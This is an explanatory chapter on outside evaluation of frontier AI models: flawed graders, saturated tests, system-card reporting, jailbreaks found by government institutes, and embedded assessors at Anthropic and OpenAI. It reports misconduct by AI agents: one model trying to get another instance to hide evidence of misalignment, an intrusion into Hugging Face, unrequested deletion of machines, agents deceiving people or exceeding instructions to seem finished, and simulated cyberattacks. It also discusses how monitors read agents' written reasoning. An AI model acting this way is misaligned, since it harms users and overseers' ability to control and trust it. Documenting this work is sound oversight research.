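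A grader can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to health questions against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers were about 45% longer. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. How much to adjust is a judgement, so a ranking that depends on it is a poor basis for choosing between the models.

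### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when it can no longer separate strong models, even if their scores are not near 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's length-adjusted score on HealthBench was 57.0, slightly below the 57.7 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where better models can't score much higher because of noise in the test. On the newer HealthBench Professional, Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5 scored 46.2, an improvement that an evaluator using only HealthBench would have missed.

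Saturation is more serious when a developer needs a test to rule out a danger. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and found that they had either used a different or easier standard or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

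The follow-up questions were reasonable, but asking only the people who gave the worrying answer could bias the result. Some of the other eleven might have misunderstood the question too. Mowshowitz also objects that the survey asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely. A developer that wants to rule out a danger should care about a 10% chance.

The same model also came close to the limit of METR's older task set. Lee explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks.

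METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. Longer tasks solve the ceiling problem only until the next models arrive. Lee adds that tasks with clear answers leave out much of real work, where goals change and people may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

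### What METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5 adds

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which it called preliminary. It had tested the model on five tasks to help determine whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

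One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a collection of rated arguments. METR stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment or checked whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies. This statement helps keep readers from taking a capability test as evidence that the model is well behaved.

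METR had ten business days of access through an API, which suits the first question better than the second, about what had happened inside the company. Anthropic wrote in its system card that outside testing was "consistent with" its own finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, but test results can be consistent with a finding even when the test was not a strong check on it.

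A later METR investigation, with much deeper access to Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. If AI caused slightly more than half of the increase, for example, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5. But anyone who took the September test as independent confirmation was relying on much weaker evidence than METR gathered later.

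### A checklist for reading a published result

1. Check how the evaluator counted cheating, and how much the score changes under a different treatment.
2. Find out whether people read the transcripts, and how many they read.
3. For a behaviour test, look for signs that the model recognised it, and for a comparison with real use.
4. For a low score on a dangerous ability, check the number of refusals, whether the evaluator used a helpful-only version or fine-tuning, and whether the model also did badly on related harmless tasks.
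5. Check that someone has shown that the tasks are solvable and that the grader accepts valid answers.
6. Compare the scores of several recent models. If they are all close together, look for a harder test.
7. See whether both ends of the uncertainty interval would lead to the same decision.
8. Read what the evaluator says it did not test.

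## Reporting the findings and what they change

Outside testers usually send their findings to the developer first, while it can still change the model or its safeguards. The public sees a version later, often a single paragraph written by the developer.

### From preliminary results to a published report

The first results can arrive just days before launch, as when METR shared its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days ahead. At this stage, either side may catch a mistake, such as a filter that should have been off or a task that nobody could complete. The developer then summarises the work in its system card, and the evaluator may publish its own report if the contract allows it.

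Corrections can continue after release. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, so it planned to repeat the tests on that model and report any differences. OpenAI also edits its system cards after publishing them. It changed some plots in the GPT-5.6 card on 27 June 2026 and added a new set of attack results in August, so anyone citing a card should note the date.

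When both a summary and a full report exist, it helps to read both. METR published three widely differing estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and trusted none of them. OpenAI's system card correctly reports METR's doubts and its conclusion about automated AI research, but omits the estimates. It also omits METR's concern that later models might learn to evade detection, and its report that Sol had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI adds its own explanation, that Sol's cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. Someone who read only the card would learn METR's conclusion but get a milder picture of the evidence.

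### Checking a system card against STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about their tests of dangerous abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but much of it would suit other subjects. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a poor test can meet the standard if the developer describes it fully.

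The table applies the standard's six parts to four tests in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI used these four tests to decide whether the models could help a novice create a known biological threat.

| Part of STREAM | What the card gives | What its text leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | The feared harm, and a warning threshold for each test | A sample question with the model's answer |
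| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions (350, 108, 60 and 156) | Who or what graded the short answers in two of the tests |
| Elicitation | A general statement that OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolds | The exact checkpoint, and the prompts and tools for each test |
| Model's performance | The best score on each test, with an adjustment for refusals on one | The number of runs |
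| Baseline | The number of experts behind three of the thresholds (36, 19 and 12) | The number of experts behind the fourth |
| Interpretation | The risk rating, the reasons for it, and what kind of study might change it | A forecast for later models, and how long OpenAI had to interpret the results before release |

The missing information about grading is probably the most serious gap, because 264 of the 674 questions asked for short written answers. If a language model graded them, readers need to know how often it agreed with human experts. The baselines also call for some caution, because one threshold is the score that the top fifth of 12 experts reached, so it depends on two or three people.

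These gaps don't weaken OpenAI's conclusion much, because the models passed three of the four thresholds and OpenAI rated them highly capable only as a precaution.

The card has to meet a higher standard when it rules out the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI used three tests, and Sol stayed below the threshold on all of them. But two of the thresholds had changed since the GPT-5.5 card in April. The threshold for predicting which proteins bind to a target fell from 50% to 30%, which makes a warning more likely. A warning became less likely on a test of designing DNA sequences, where the threshold rose from an 80% win rate over an existing method to 90%. OpenAI bases the new thresholds on its specialists' judgement and a survey of 20 outside experts, which may well be an improvement, but it does not mention the old ones.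 STREAM asks developers to state which results would disprove their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance, so that readers can spot a threshold that changed after the scores were known.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement. OpenAI did part of this when it kept its scenarios for new biological threats private and shared them with selected outsiders, but it did not name the outsiders or include a statement from them in the card.

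### Faults that developers fixed

The best-documented effect of outside testing is that developers fix what the testers find. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

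CAISI made this discovery by attacking the version that was already public, so the case is not a success of pre-release testing. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked, which may have saved time, but the discovery depended on the work continuing after launch.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards changed a product before release. The institute began this work in May 2025 and met OpenAI's teams about once a week. It sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to fix faults in the product, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain some of its classifiers. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that UK AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI patched all of them before release.

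OpenAI reported that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests.

Patching one attack gives little indication of how many others remain. When UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round up to the launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, so an ordinary attacker would probably need much longer. OpenAI released the model before UK AISI had completed a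 round without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Risk ratings and release dates

There is much less evidence that outside tests change a developer's risk rating. There seems to be no public case where an outside result alone raised or lowered a rating. METR's advice on gpt-oss changed the experiments behind a rating, but nobody has shown that it changed the rating itself.

Outside findings have mostly agreed with what the developer already believed. CAISI, for example, found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's biological abilities over a helpful-only GPT-5, and OpenAI kept the new model at the High level. This agreement may mean that developers rate their models accurately, but it may also reflect how hard it is to change a rating. OpenAI already rates its leading models High in biology and hacking, so an outsider could raise either rating only by demonstrating a Critical ability, which is hard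 to do in a week.

Developers and governments have delayed, restricted or withdrawn several models in 2026, but for other reasons.

| Model | What happened | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic limited access to selected partners | Anthropic's own tests |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic took them offline after release | A government order, reportedly prompted by a jailbreak that a partner found |
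| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI began with about 20 partners | A government request |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI held it back in September | OpenAI's own tests |

GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to a release that depended on outside test results. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the government supported a broad launch, provided no concerns arose during the extra testing period. The launch went ahead, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have stopped it.

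A developer may hold back a finished model because of its behaviour, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that she also described a trade-off, because the model was less inclined than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult.

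Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) attributes the cancellation to internal testing. On the same day, UK AISI published a study of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than its predecessors. The fault is related, and OpenAI may have known of the findings in advance, but there is no public evidence that they affected the decision.

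The public record shows that outside testers often get faults fixed, but it contains no case of a developer cancelling a release because an independent evaluator objected. Evaluations may have influenced releases without the public knowing. A developer that delays a launch by a week after a bad result doesn't have to explain why, and the evaluator's contract may forbid disclosing the reason.

### Who cleared GPT-5.5

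The company normally makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside evaluators supply some of the evidence but have no vote.

The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 drew criticism of this arrangement. After six hours of expert work, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak that made the model give forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

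In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim objected that a private company was "grading its own homework", with no obligation to listen to the testers it had invited. Hashim did not claim that the model was dangerous, and accepted that the new safeguards might hold and that monitoring and account bans gave extra protection.

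Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called the tests "pretty thin" and was not confident that they would detect a new dangerous ability or alignment problem. Mowshowitz still concluded from other signs, including people's reactions to the model, that it was far enough from the danger point.

OpenAI used the model's system card to answer the question about safeguards. Other outside red teams had also attacked the hacking safeguards, and the final launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak they found that OpenAI had verified. OpenAI (2026) called the safeguards its strongest to date and said it had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners.

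OpenAI's evidence shows that it fixed the attacks it knew about, but not whether a skilled team could find another, which was Hashim's question. UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 a few months later makes that worry more credible. Since the original jailbreak took only six hours to develop, OpenAI could probably have corrected the configuration and let UK AISI try again without a long delay. A second test would not have proved the model safe, but it would have given readers an independent check on the safeguards OpenAI actually launched.

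### Danger before release

Even a perfect test just before launch would come too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that pre-release testing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue its own goals during internal use or even training.

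Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can close the API to end misuse by customers, and it can stop its own staff from using the model. But once the model exists, someone can steal it, even if the company never trains or runs it again. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strict security long before there is a product to sell.

METR mainly recommends testing earlier, at the latest before staff begin using a model widely. It also wants developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do, secure them against theft, monitor their use inside the company, and protect whistleblowers.

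Events in 2026 supported the part of the argument about models acting against their developers' wishes. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports. Less dramatic incidents happened in everyday work at OpenAI. In one, an employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and deleted working files. In September, OpenAI paused training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026).

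The Hugging Face breach also complicates METR's advice, since the test itself caused the harm. Testing a model earlier means running it when the developer knows less about it, so the test environment has to be secure before testing starts.

### What a test at release can still do

METR considers tests before release probably necessary because they can prevent harm from outsiders who would use the model for cybercrime or to learn how to make weapons. A public launch may give millions of strangers access within a day, whereas employees are a fairly small group that the company can monitor.

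Some safeguards also can't be tested realistically until shortly before launch, when the filters, account bans and product settings that protect the public version take their final form. Several of the faults that UK AISI found in 2025 were in those settings. The developer of an open-weight model can't take back downloaded copies, so the days before release are the last chance to act on a finding.

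A late finding can also make the next model safer to use inside the company. If testers find that a model goes beyond its instructions, the developer can restrict its successor's access to credentials and important data from the first day of internal use, before anyone has tested the new model for the same fault.

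## Evaluators working inside the company

A week of testing just before launch can't show what a model did during training or how the developer's own staff have been using it. In 2026, several evaluators therefore began to examine companies as well as models over weeks or months, and some worked as embedded assessors.

METR's publication list reflects the change. Its 2026 entries include two pre-release evaluations of single models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and four reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. Outsiders have also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents and found new weaknesses in both.

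Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. This is a reason to examine models earlier but not to use outsiders, and Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could. However, an outsider can study sensitive records in confidence and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without revealing its methods. Detecting a scheming model also takes different skills from building one, and an outside team can use those skills at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if outside assessment becomes normal practice rather than a favour from one cooperative developer.

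### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR piloted the new approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

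METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after those decisions. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report.

In the report, METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked for means, motive and opportunity.

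It assessed the means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

To assess the agents' motives, METR collected incidents, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It put little weight on benchmarks of models' tendencies, which makes sense because models often recognise when they are being tested.

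To judge the opportunity, METR needed to know whether a monitor could spot a plan in an agent's written reasoning. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. An evaluator with only API access could not have established either point.

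METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected one against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this limit on the risk needed fewer caveats than METR's earlier work did. It also argues that, for risks from misalignment, repeating such an assessment periodically is much more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale. The conclusion dates quickly, however, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

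Any company in the pilot could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left because it disliked the direction. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were left out without a note. METR says it let companies withdraw quietly partly because its work depends on good relations with them. One reader responded that the evaluator needs this relationship more than the company does.

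### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher into the company to try to reconstruct what had happened. They planned to stay two days but ended up spending six over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, so the original plan would have left them with a much poorer record.

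Three people could not read all the material in six days, which limited the benefit of having more access. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

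OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

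### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of the plan. On 15 October, the company described three tiers of access, as Reuters reported:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
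2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can dispute them in public.
3. Evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with about the same right to publish as in the second tier. Only METR is at this level.

Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

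The last exception could matter a good deal. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR relied on architectural information to show that the models had to write down any long chain of reasoning. If a later model could do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the text would become less useful, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the architecture might not learn why. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. To guard against leaks, METR keeps the embedded team's work hidden even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

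Anthropic has set four conditions for evaluators of frontier models. They must have expertise, including the ability to tell when an evaluation has failed, and be financially and operationally independent of the developer. They also need the freedom to publish and enough access to examine how the developer trained a model and how the model's safeguards work. Evaluators in the first tier don't yet qualify because they can't publish without Anthropic's approval. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

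Another evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, is due to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic named it in September as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It gave each a separate task and presented the work partly as a way to keep its promises under the White House Accord. Depending on the task, assessors can talk to researchers and use model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

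Apollo Research is looking for signs that models could work covertly against OpenAI. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims support one another. For example, a clean record of internal use is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an attempt.

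METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organizations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Outsiders know very little about how results affect those decisions, so the follow-up may be more informative than the first assessment.

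Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other three assessments do.

| | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors |
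| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo Research; not stated for the others |
| Duration | Not stated | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce; not stated for the others |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Models, records and tools that OpenAI has agreed to for each task, but no access to its internal Slack |
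| Contact with employees | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo Research and Transluce can speak to approved employees, and Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| Publication | METR publishes without approval | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction justified | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for one just because a finding is unfavourable |

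Apollo Research's terms also allow it to publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or, if it had no access to them, ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's account as a finding.

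Employees can be wrong, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation, so there is good reason for this rule. But it also lets the company decide whether to confirm a damaging fact that the assessor can't check any other way.

### The dispute over publication

The terms Anthropic gave METR in October were better than those under discussion shortly before. In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly begun to change.

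Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. The two accounts are compatible because the company's lowest tier requires approval.

OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. This is an improvement on the arrangement in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

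The companies worried that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which might prevent leaks but could also discourage employees from speaking frankly. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This makes leaks less likely, but it gives up part of the advantage that Apollo Research claims for outsiders, who can use what they learn about model scheming across several developers.

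The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, which makes it hard to settle what a company may redact. For its November report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, for example, METR interviewed researchers and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of their progress. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that a full account of what was driving the acceleration would help competitors and show others how to go faster.

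That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but a second qualified evaluator could still check them in confidence, which would address much of the concern about verification.

In September, evaluators also published a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful because a company can easily miss or suppress an inconvenient answer if it chooses who speaks to an assessor and knows what they say.

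### Does OpenAI offer "employee-like access"?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of this promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors had narrow tasks, could not read the company's internal Slack and could talk only to approved colleagues, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program*. If other employees approach Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

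Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The three had a grievance against OpenAI, but they also had inside knowledge of such work. Mowshowitz points out that they were ostensibly fired for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

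OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

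Both sides have a point. Source code, training data and unreleased checkpoints are far more than evaluators used to get through an API. But the agreements don't provide employee-like access in the ordinary sense of the words. An employee can read a discussion in another team's channel and ask about something nobody planned to show them, and OpenAI's assessors can't. This is how people find problems they weren't looking for.

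The four assessments have narrow tasks, and none examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz considers checking this an embedded evaluator's primary job, but he still welcomes the agreements and thinks all four assessors are good choices.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. Like a bank, a developer knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

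The greatest difference between bank examiners and METR is who appoints them. A regulator assigns examiners to a bank, and the bank can't remove them for findings it dislikes. Anthropic chose METR, and no law prevents it from choosing someone else next year. METR's right to publish without a veto protects its current findings but doesn't guarantee it continued access to the company.

METR compares well with US bank regulators on payment, because it takes no money from AI companies, while national banks pay fees to their regulator. Payment matters more in AI than in banking, because an AI developer can hire a cheaper or friendlier assessor, while a bank can't choose its examiner. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors.

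Bank examiners can also demand records, and the regulator behind them can order a bank to change its practices. METR can see only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and can't order the company to act on what it finds. It can publish its criticism, which puts real pressure on a company that wants the public's trust. On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report, calling the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed.

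Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects that the team is too small. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, but "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Krell told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell thinks they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The Hugging Face investigators' reliance on AI agents suggests that keeping up is a real problem, though METR's team has more time and can concentrate on the questions that matter most.

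Some scholars want government-licensed private organisations to supervise developers. The state would set the safety outcomes, and the licensed organisations would compete to certify that developers meet them. Dean Ball, one supporter, also compares the idea with bank supervision. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against letting developers choose who oversees them. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but if developers choose among the licensed ones, each evaluator still has a reason to be more lenient than its competitors. A public body could remove that reason by assigning evaluators itself.

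### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of the auditing organisation AVERI, proposed more demanding oversight than either company later adopted. It recommends that outside auditors verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, internal use of models, security against theft and how it makes decisions. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

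The paper explains that a set of narrow assessments may not be enough, because parts of a company can each look safe alone but be dangerous in combination. For example, a monitor might work well in a test, while the team that receives its alerts has no authority to stop a training run. Someone has to look at both to see the fault. Under the paper's approach, individual audits can specialise as long as together they cover the company.

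The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can use. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this as the highest level reached in practice at the time and recommends it as the baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. The paper sets it as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

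Auditors can't yet reach levels 3 and 4. At the highest level, they could rule out any important deception by the company. METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes some way towards level 2, since METR's team can see internal material that Anthropic did not select for it. OpenAI's agreements provide deep access in some areas but are much narrower.

Under the proposal, an audit result would also include the assumptions behind it and expire when they no longer held. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would run between reviews. This suits a technology that changes within weeks, although it would require many more auditors than exist today.

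To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one. In a dispute like the one over METR's November report, someone outside management could then see the redacted text.

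Trade secrets would still need protection. The paper suggests letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise information that the company can't share directly, but the Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests that auditors would have to check such summaries carefully.

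The paper also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It would be a non-profit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Governments could encourage developers to accept audits by requiring them in public contracts and by deciding which AI risks insurers may exclude.

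Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, and their organisations would benefit from more demand for audits. These organisations would also be among the first whose accreditation the new body could revoke.

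## Arranging to have a model trained for one organisation

Some outside organisations want to change a model rather than test it. For example, a hospital may want a model trained to work with its record system, or a legal publisher may want one trained on more case law. The work can take anywhere from an afternoon to two years, and the cheapest options are often enough.

### From a better prompt to a new model

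The simplest option is to leave the model as it is. The customer writes better instructions, adds worked examples or sets up retrieval, in which software searches the customer's documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. Retrieval suits facts that change often, because updating a document is easier than retraining a model.

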